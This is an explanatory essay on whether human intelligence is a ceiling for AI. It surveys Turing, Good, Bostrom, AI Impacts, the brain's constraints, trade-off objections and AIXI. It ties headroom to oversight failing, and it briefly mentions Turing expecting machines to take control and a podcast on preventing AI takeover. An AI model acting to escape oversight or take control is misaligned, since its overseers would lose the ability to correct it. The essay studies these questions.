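# Is human intelligence a ceiling for AI? The arguments, the evidence, and what they mean for alignment

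## What it means to say that human intelligence is not the limit

To say that human intelligence is not the limit is to claim that machines can become more capable than people at cognitive work, because nothing in nature makes the human level the highest that a system can reach. Alan Turing put forward a version of this claim in 1951, and many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) still start from it. The claim matters to those arguments because of its implications for oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, check what an AI system does and correct it. If systems can become far more capable than the people who check them, oversight may fail. A great deal then depends on alignment, which is whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend, or what is good for people. The claim needs to be tested case by case, from the brain and the laws of physics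 to board games, mathematics and drug trials.

In this report, the ceiling of a task is the best performance that any system could reach with the information and resources available. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. "Human level" means roughly what a typical person can do on most cognitive tasks, which is far below what the best experts can do. A system is superhuman at a task if it beats the best humans at that task, however badly it does at others, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks.

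People who argue about whether intelligence stops at the human level often have different propositions in mind:

- Humans are already at the ceiling, or so near it that no machine could do much better.
- Nothing special stops machines at the human level. The ceiling might still lie only a little way above it.
- There is much headroom above the human level.
- There is no ceiling at all.

### Are people already at the ceiling?

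Few writers assert that human intelligence is the limit, though some decline to rule it out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises several objections by Walsh (2016) to the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, including that a fundamental, perhaps physical, upper bound might make it hard to be much smarter than humans. This objection describes a possibility but doesn't show that the bound is near human level. Hutter (2012) goes a little further in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considering whether people may already be close to the best possible achievers of goals, since behaviour that earlier observers called irrational often turns out to be rational once somebody identifies the person's actual goals. Hutter writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

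*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives a more technical reason why some experts think the human level is special. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person following rules with a pencil and unlimited paper can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In that sense, no machine can solve a problem that a person could not. But this equivalence assumes unlimited time. A person could in principle work through a modern chess program by hand, but choosing a single move would take much longer than a lifetime. The thesis therefore does not limit how well or how fast anything can perform.

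### Turing, Good and Bostrom

Turing made his statement in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He suggested that once machines could think at all, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. On this view, nothing special stops machines at the human level. Turing did not estimate how far beyond it they might go.

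The statistician I. J. Good made the larger claim, that AI could go far beyond human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which means much the same as superintelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

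Good also guessed how far an ultraintelligent machine would be from a human-level one. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then a machine at double the cost could "fairly probably" be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support this guess. The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because each new machine can improve on the last only while there is room for improvement. *The Singularity May Be Near*, which is favorable to Good's idea, concedes that nobody has shown such improvement to be possible, and calls this probably the best objection to an intelligence explosion.

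Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind could exceed ours, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarised in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks that nobody knows how intelligent a machine could be, but that machines can certainly be much more intelligent than biological minds.

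The forms give different advantages in ordinary tasks. In Grace's example of looking up a fact on the internet, somebody working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. The distinction also weakens the case for a human ceiling, because even if no reasoning could be better in quality than human reasoning, a machine could reason the same way faster, or in a million copies. Hutter accepts that minds at the upper bound could still differ in speed and in the information they have, but he doubts that speed should count as intelligence, and suspects that there is a limit to what any amount of thinking can extract from limited information.

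Most recent statements hold that nothing stops machines at the human level and that there is much room above it, but explicitly reject unlimited intelligence. An article by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, says there is no reason to expect humans to be near the most effective design. It predicts systems that would hugely outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion without being "infinitely intelligent". *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), calls it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least once collectives of AI systems are counted. It requires a superintelligence to reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The date matters because a comparison with humans means little unless it specifies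 their tools. People perform better with better tools, and a group with good enough tools could build a superintelligence and let it do the task.

### From brains to superhuman machines

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the most explicit version of the reasoning, in ten steps. It defines "superhuman AI" as a set of systems that together do virtually every task as well as the people who are best at it, and some tasks substantially better.

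The argument starts from the fact that human brains exist, so physics permits human-level intelligence. This needs a small qualification, because no single brain does every job as well as the person who is best at it. A machine that could do so might have to store far more than one brain holds, at far greater cost. AI Impacts therefore uses humanity as a whole as its proof that such intelligence is possible, and counts the cost of each task as the labour of the one person who does it.

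The next step, that there is room for improvement above human intelligence, is thinly argued. AI Impacts knows of no reason to expect that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. It gives Go as an example of a game in which people leave room for improvement, and adds that machines could do even the tasks people have mastered faster or more cheaply. But it says it has seen no careful accounting of how much room there is across tasks. Not knowing of a limit is decent evidence against one only if people have looked hard for it, and in 2022 few had. The following step supports the conclusion better because it gives positive reasons. Machines escape several constraints under which brains evolved, and they have large advantages in speed, size and ease of copying. AI Impacts concludes from these steps that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible.

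Something can be possible even if nobody is able to make it. The water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes was in a possible arrangement, but people may never be able to reproduce that arrangement on purpose. AI Impacts gives a second example, from computing. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters, and someone who has only the string may have no practical way to construct an input that produces it, even though one exists. People already make human brains by having children, but this doesn't show that they can make a different thing with the same abilities.

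AI Impacts sees two natural reasons why something possible might not be feasible. People may be unable to work out a precise enough description of it, or unable to carry the description out. AI Impacts then judges that neither seems to apply to superhuman intelligence, and moves on. This is the weakest step in the argument, because building a better mind could well resemble the hash problem, in that it would mean searching for a program that nobody knows how to specify. A better reply is that the Niagara Falls and hash examples each require a very specific result, whereas many different programs would count as superhuman, and a search has to find only one of them.

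The argument also draws on what existing systems can do. In 2022 AI Impacts pointed to programs that recognised images and wrote human-like text, and reasoned that it would be somewhat surprising if the remaining progress required very different methods. That support is much stronger now. Genewein and colleagues credit current AI with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and with translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They consider today's models superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to match a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Some tasks have therefore already been shown to be feasible for AI, but the feasibility of superhuman performance across all tasks still has to be inferred from its possibility in principle.

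The last steps of the argument go from the claim that superhuman AI is feasible to the claim that it will be built. Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, so companies have a strong incentive to make it. AI Impacts calls this relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive. The estimate of value also assumes that the best feasible system is well above human level, so the argument relies a second time on a gap that nobody has measured.

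### Two ways for a task to have little headroom

Grace returned to the gap in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also from 2022, and called the amount of headroom an open question. Her guess was "a lot, but it isn't obvious". Headroom varies from task to task, and a task can have little of it for two opposite reasons.

Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. A careful player never loses at tic-tac-toe, and no machine can improve on that within the rules. Grace also points to things from which people already get most of the possible value. She reckons forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a machine that improves them twice as fast as human designers would add very little.

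Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, are so hard that nobody can do them well. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is worthless, whoever makes it. Grace thinks AI probably cannot predict the weather much further ahead than people can. The ceiling on such a task is low, and people with computers may already be close to it.

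On both kinds of task, even a perfect machine would do little more than tie with the best people. So when a machine levels off near human performance, it may have reached the limit of its ability, or the task may leave little room to do better. We can't tell which without knowing something about the task.

Grace expects much more headroom where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic, where they can hold only a few digits at a time. Grace also expects it in work where thinking time is the bottleneck and finishing twice as fast is twice as good. Contests have headroom too, because a player gains from being better than the opponent however good both already are, but these improvements might not make anyone better off. If superb AI prosecutors faced superb AI defence lawyers, both might outclass every human lawyer while the courts' verdicts stayed the same.

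### Why "no ceiling at all" is more than the argument needs

The idea of unlimited intelligence gets most of its plausibility from mathematical models. Models in which AI speeds up AI research often let a capability *A* grow at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this will happen, and takes the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point. Exponential growth also has no limit, but with a small extra term the model becomes d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, which starts out almost exactly like exponential growth and then flattens at the level *K*. While *A* is still far below *K*, it is very hard to tell from measurements of growth whether there is a ceiling.

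An infinity can also come from the choice of scale. Hutter imagines scoring chess programs so that perfect play has intelligence *I* = 1. A program that keeps improving approaches 1 but never passes it. If we score the same program by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, its score grows to infinity, although it plays the same chess.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a short argument that a ceiling must exist. If compute, the amount of calculation a system may use, is fixed at 10⁴⁰ operations, for example, there are only finitely many different sets of operations the system could perform. So for any particular notion of "best", some program must be the smartest, or tie for it. Christiano thought there was probably no bound with unlimited compute and programs of unlimited length. Even then, a system with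 a given goal in a given situation has some best course of action, but finding it would almost certainly mean simulating every universe the system might be in, which is far too slow for any physical machine. AIXI, a mathematical model of the most intelligent possible agent, is a ceiling that is unreachable in this way.

Christiano's argument leaves open how the smartest program compares with people. It could be slightly better than a good scientist, or so much better that no scientist could follow its work. The case for alignment requires something like the second possibility, on the tasks that matter, and it still holds if progress stops there. Ord similarly allows that models of explosive growth can be right about a very large range of capabilities even if growth eventually levels off, as long as it levels off many orders of magnitude above where it began.

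## The human brain and the constraints it evolved under

The human brain shows that about 1.4 kilograms of living tissue is enough for human-level intelligence. But evolution could only produce brains that mothers could give birth to and foragers could feed, and machines don't have these constraints. People look very intelligent compared with other animals, but *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests using a scale that runs from zero to whatever is physically possible. The brain's constraints are a reason to doubt that people are near the top of that scale.

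### Energy, skulls and slow nerves

The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021). A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain runs on about 20. In newborns, the brain uses 60 per cent of the body's energy. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, so a brain that used more energy had to help them survive or reproduce enough to make up for it. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The brain does a great deal with its 20 watts, so the data centre isn't five million times as capable, but engineers can make up for inefficiency by supplying more power, which evolution could not do.

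Birth set a second limit on brain size. Walking upright restricts the width of the pelvis, and so the size of a baby's head. Babies could have done more of their growing after birth, but a longer childhood was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now. It isn't clear how much this limit reduced human intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability between people.

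Neurons are also slow. Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second on average, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less. Signals in machines could travel about four million times as fast, at roughly the speed of light, according to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about machine intelligence. A nerve signal takes about two milliseconds to cross a brain, and light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a machine could in principle be as large as a small country and still pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Because neurons are slow, the brain also can't rapidly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row. It compensates by doing an enormous number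 of things at once.

### Ten bits per second

Little of that parallel work shows up in what people do. Zheng and Meister estimated how much information passes through a person who is carrying out a task, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A very fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

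2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Tasks that don't depend on quick fingers give similar results. One competitor studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The estimates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising strings of ones and zeros, to as many as 50, for recognising objects. By comparison, the cells that detect colour in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

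The low figure depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text comes out the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

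Even for conscious tasks, the figure measures how fast people make choices, not how good those choices are. A chess grandmaster who spends three minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most five bits, or about 0.03 bits per second, but may still find a move that nobody else in the room would have seen. So ten bits per second isn't a measure of intelligence, though it does limit how quickly a person can take in what matters for a task and act on it.

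People also seem to pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. One explanation Zheng and Meister discuss is that the first brains steered animals towards food. An animal is in only one place and can make only one movement at a time, and human thought may have inherited this one-at-a-time design. Zheng and Meister expect machines to work at thousands of bits per second, and to excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling. The second prediction doesn't follow, since a faster computer running a bad method may only reach bad answers sooner.

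### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over biological intelligence. They all come from the fact that an AI system is a program, which can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, and they all grow with compute:

- AI can take in and put out information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds, and better hardware widens the channel further. A system that acts in the physical world also needs sensors and motors that can keep up.
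- It can think faster. Extra compute can speed up a single line of reasoning or run many lines side by side, which people apparently cannot do.
- Its working memory can be far larger. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, according to the classic estimate cited in *Artificial Stupidity*, while a computer's memory grows with the hardware that its owner buys.
- It can move to another computer, perhaps even while it is running, or spread itself over several. Existing systems therefore benefit from each improvement in hardware.
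- Anyone with the files can copy it perfectly, including everything it has learned. It takes decades to train a second human expert, but a second copy of a trained AI system needs only another computer to run on.
- Copies can share what they learn. Identical systems can even average the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, so that each one benefits from the experience of all. With more compute, more copies can gather experience.

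The compute available to AI has been growing quickly, unlike that of the human brain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold each year. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will level off near human intelligence, largely because of these advantages. But they warn that diminishing returns or hard limits on compute might determine how far AI gets, and that even a system well beyond people might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate. They also discuss a possible drawback of high bandwidth, an idea they credit to Lawrence (2024). People can communicate so little information that they have to form deep, compact models of the world and of each other, which a machine with high bandwidth might never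 need to do. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether it gives enough.

The list is strong evidence for what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. It is weaker evidence for quality superintelligence, because a million fast copies of a mediocre thinker might only produce more mediocre thought.

### Differences between people

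Differences in ability between people are more direct evidence about quality. Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate in physics, told a former student that the mathematician John von Neumann was faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi was faster than the student. Yet any two people differ at only about one in a thousand positions in their DNA. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) argues that the genetic variants people already carry could combine to produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person.

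Suppose that *N* = 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability, each by a small amount, and that their effects add up. One standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average, then corresponds to roughly √*N* = 100 variants. Someone like von Neumann, perhaps six standard deviations above average, would have about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. A person with every favourable variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average, but random breeding would practically never produce one.

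The figure of 100 standard deviations is too high even on Hsu's assumptions, because the formula doesn't account for how common the favourable variants are. In a more detailed example, Hsu assumes that the average person has 9,000 of the 10,000 favourable variants and that one standard deviation corresponds to about 33 variants. Gaining the remaining 1,000 would then be an increase of about 30 standard deviations. The estimate of 10,000 variants is also rough, because it came from a few thousand people and the noise in the data was larger than the signal.

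Breeding experiments make the general idea more plausible. After more than 100 generations of selection, the oil content of the highest and lowest strains of maize differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. But genetic effects that add up among ordinary people may not keep adding up far outside the normal range, where energy and skull size might limit the brain. Standard deviations also describe a person's position relative to other people, so nobody knows what someone 30 standard deviations above average could do. I think the argument shows that the best human so far is probably not the best possible, which is good evidence against a ceiling at that level. It doesn't show how much more a better mind could achieve, or that anyone can build a machine to match it.

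### The trade-off objection

Breeding for one trait can damage others, and some critics think intelligence involves similar tradeoffs. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that no mind can be the best at everything, because engineers "can only have tradeoffs". A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than people in other ways. Kelly also asked what evidence shows that the limit of intelligence "is not us".

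The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the objection in an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, first published the same year. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if an algorithm does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on the rest. Hoel admits that the theorems cover all possible problems, including unlikely ones, and relies instead on a looser principle from evolution. No organism could resist heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

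Hoel's argument may well be right about perfection, but superhuman AI doesn't have to be perfect. One of Hoel's readers replied that the theorems don't stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a mind that is already as good as its resources allow, and Hoel gives no evidence that human minds are. AI also doesn't have to be a single mind. A general system that uses a chess program for chess and a calculator for sums gets much of the benefit of specialisation while remaining general.

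Human abilities don't trade off against each other in the way the objection predicts, either. Hsu reports that essentially all basic mental abilities correlate positively, so someone who is good at mathematics is more likely than average to be good with words. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, makes the same point and traces many of the known trade-offs to biology. For example, packing neurons more densely seems to help with complex information, but it requires smaller neurons, and cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they would start to misfire at random. A machine might also switch between styles of thinking to suit the task, whereas people are stuck with theirs.

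A more general version of the objection is that if a cleverer brain were worth having, we would have evolved one already. In a discussion of how to enhance people, Bostrom and colleagues give three kinds of answer, all of which apply even better to machines. The trade-offs may have changed, as they did when food became plentiful. Evolution may have been unable to reach a useful design. And evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at mathematics or chip design. Bostrom and colleagues also advise caution, because evolution has often used primitive means to do things that modern engineers still can't.

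In an update to his essay, Hoel concedes that single AI systems can do very well across many tasks. He expects AI of roughly human generality within his lifetime, but still holds that true superintelligence is impossible. The concession matters because the original essay used the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well on another as evidence for the principle.

### Culture and individual brains

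The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mainly to culture, the skills and knowledge that groups build up over generations, and much less to individual intelligence. European explorers, however clever, sometimes starved in places where local people had lived well for centuries. If Henrich is right, a machine that was only cleverer than any one person might not achieve much.

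Test scores give this view some support. Hsu notes that raw scores on cognitive tests rose by as much as two standard deviations over the last century, and credits this largely to schooling and better living conditions. Much of what we call intelligence evidently depends on what people have been taught.

But developers train language models on a large part of what people have written down, so the models begin with much of human culture. They may also add to it faster. People have to put what they know into words, and their listeners have to reconstruct it, and some of it is lost at each step. Copies of an AI system can pass on much more of what they learn, so Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually evolve much faster than ours. The objection does show that AI should be compared with a whole society, including its libraries and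 laboratories, which is much harder to surpass than one clever person. People also gained much of their culture by trying things out in the world, and faster thinking doesn't always speed that up.

### Are people "universal explainers"?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think as people do, but denies that they could think in a fundamentally better way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. The idea resembles the Church–Turing thesis, that a person with pencil and paper can compute whatever a computer can. In Deutsch's view, a machine could outdo people only in speed and memory.

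It's hard to know whether this is true. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one, so the Church–Turing thesis doesn't prove that people can reach every explanation. But even if Deutsch is right that von Neumann and an average student are both universal explainers, von Neumann could still prove far more in a year. Kelly, who doesn't believe in superintelligence, points out that in the real world time can make the difference between life and death.

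The differences that Deutsch allows could be enormous. A mind that worked like a good scientist's, but a thousand times faster, would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in ten bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than four gigabytes. A one-gigabit internet connection delivers that much in about half a minute, though receiving information is much easier than learning from it. Memory affects what a mind can do as well as how fast it works, since someone who can hold seven items in mind may never notice a pattern that involves seventy.

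Defenders of Deutsch can answer that people may use computers for extra speed and memory. This works well for arithmetic, but less well when a person has to understand each step. A brain implant might not help much, since Zheng and Meister predict that its user would still communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get round this limit. So even if people could eventually understand anything a machine discovers, they might need decades to check what it had produced in a month.

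## AIXI, a mathematical model of the most intelligent possible agent

IQ scores and standard deviations compare people with other people, so they can't show how far people are from the best possible mind. That requires a measure that applies to any system. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known one in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI.

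### Scoring an agent in every computable world

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. Chess fits the same pattern, with the board as the observation and a reward for winning. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in it never exceeds 1. The score of an agent π is

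Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small *K*, because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have an enormous *K*, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them.

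Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

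For example, suppose there are only two environments, with *K* equal to 1 and 3. Their weights are 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and 2⁻³ = 0.125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.6 and 0.9.

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475

B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.4125

A scores higher than B, although B has the higher total reward, because A does better in the simpler environment. For a similar reason, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and mostly repeats them, scores higher than Deep Blue.

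### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*). It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Environments that predicted the latest observation well become more probable, and any that ruled it out get a probability of zero.

In the coin game, suppose AIXI has only two hypotheses: either the coins are fair, with *K* = 1, or both always land heads, with *K* = 4. The weights are 1/2 and 1/16, so AIXI starts with odds of 8 to 1 that the coins are fair. The probability of one head is then 8/9 × 1/2, or about 0.44, and the probability of two heads is 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.33, so AIXI guesses one. Suppose both coins then land heads, which fair coins do only a quarter of the time. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and two heads becomes the better guess, with a probability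 of 1/2 compared with 1/3 for one head. A single tail would eliminate the second hypothesis.

Unlike guesses about a coin, most actions affect what happens next, so AIXI also has to plan. For each possible action, it works through every observation that might follow, every action it could take next, and so on into the future. It adds up the expected rewards using its current probabilities, takes the action with the highest total, and repeats the process after the next observation. Legg and Hutter illustrate why planning matters with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns several times as much as resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead therefore has no reason to climb. Planning also gives AIXI a reason to explore, since an action that earns nothing now may provide information that is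 valuable later.

No other agent has a higher average score than AIXI, but some agents will beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes to every note. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might refuse that note by luck and survive.

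### A ceiling that no computer can reach

AIXI's score is the ceiling on this measure. It is below 1 because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Other environments give every agent the maximum reward. No agent can outscore another in either kind of environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general method for calculating *K*. Even if there were, the planning would take far too long. Leike and Hutter show that ordinary programs can still come as close as we like to AIXI's score. A program could store a table of what AIXI would do in every situation during the first million steps, say, and ignore later steps, because rewards in the distant future count for very little. But filling in the table would mean working out what AIXI would do. AIXI's score is therefore an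 upper limit for real machines, and what they can achieve with the resources they have may be far lower.

The scale between a random agent and AIXI is continuous, and the human level is not a special point on it. Genewein and colleagues describe programs that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more compute, though the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of compute to improve steadily. They also say that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, can serve as a rough version of AIXI's method of prediction. Developers would then add planning. They see this as some reason to think current methods could go well beyond human level, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

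The formula doesn't mark the human level as special, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formula doesn't mention people at all. It also doesn't show how far below AIXI they are. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would score, but suggested that they might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing what human eyes and ears take in. Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a practical test is hard to build because a computer can only approach the true score gradually. If someone proved a limit for all feasible machines and people then scored above it, that would show that brains do something no computer can, but Legg and Hutter knew of no such limit.

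The ceiling is also an average over all computable worlds, most of which nobody will ever encounter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's driving system starts with information about roads and AIXI does not. This is a little unfair, since people also have to learn to drive. Genewein and colleagues say the proper comparison is with an AIXI that has received the same training data. Even then, a specialised program might do better on a particular set of tasks, and AIXI is sure to win only when the set is broad enough. So we can't infer the ceiling for driving, or for any other single job, from the best average score over all worlds.

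AIXI shows that even perfect reasoning needs evidence. Its prediction method makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable environments, but it still makes some, which extra thought could not remove. It generally makes more when the truth is more complex.

### The score depends on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, a computer that can run any program, and measure *K* by the shortest program on that machine. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's. A fixed number of bits hardly matters when measuring how far a very long file can be compressed, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a hundred bits can change the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

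Changing the program lengths by two bits is enough to reverse the result for agents A and B. Suppose a different reference machine has a shorter program for the second environment than for the first, so that the two values of *K* are swapped. Both agents still act as before and earn the same rewards.

A: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2125

B: 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.525

Now B is more than twice as intelligent as A. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. AIXI can also score almost as low as possible when its starting probabilities come from one machine and the measure's weights come from another. They conclude that intelligence on this measure is entirely subjective.

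One of their constructions makes AIXI dogmatic. They pick some policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act, and a reference machine that gives a high starting probability to an environment where AIXI gets zero reward forever if it departs from that policy. Until it does, this environment looks just like an ordinary one, so no observation counts against it. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero. If the task is to predict a string of ones and zeros and the policy gets only every third digit right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than the half that someone tossing a coin would get right.

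More experience doesn't fix this, because AIXI never tries the actions that would show the threat is empty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but that with a bad choice of starting probabilities it does not. Extra exploration helps but can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that performs close to optimally on average in the long run, whichever reference machine it uses. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it calculates are very likely to be disastrous.

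One possible defence is that these reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged the problem in 2007, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require that the machine be easy to simulate on a standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard.

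The criticism means that we can't use a single formula to find the limits of intelligence. It also doesn't support the idea that people are at the ceiling. If a computer could simulate a person, then some reference machine puts that person almost at the top of the scale, but another puts an agent that does nothing almost at the top too.

### Is there a single scale at all?

Some critics would object to Legg and Hutter's attempt to reduce intelligence to one number in the first place. Kelly argued in his 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. In his view, nobody can rank a parrot, dolphin, squirrel, octopus and gorilla by intelligence. He compares minds to symphonies, which differ in melody and tempo as well as loudness.

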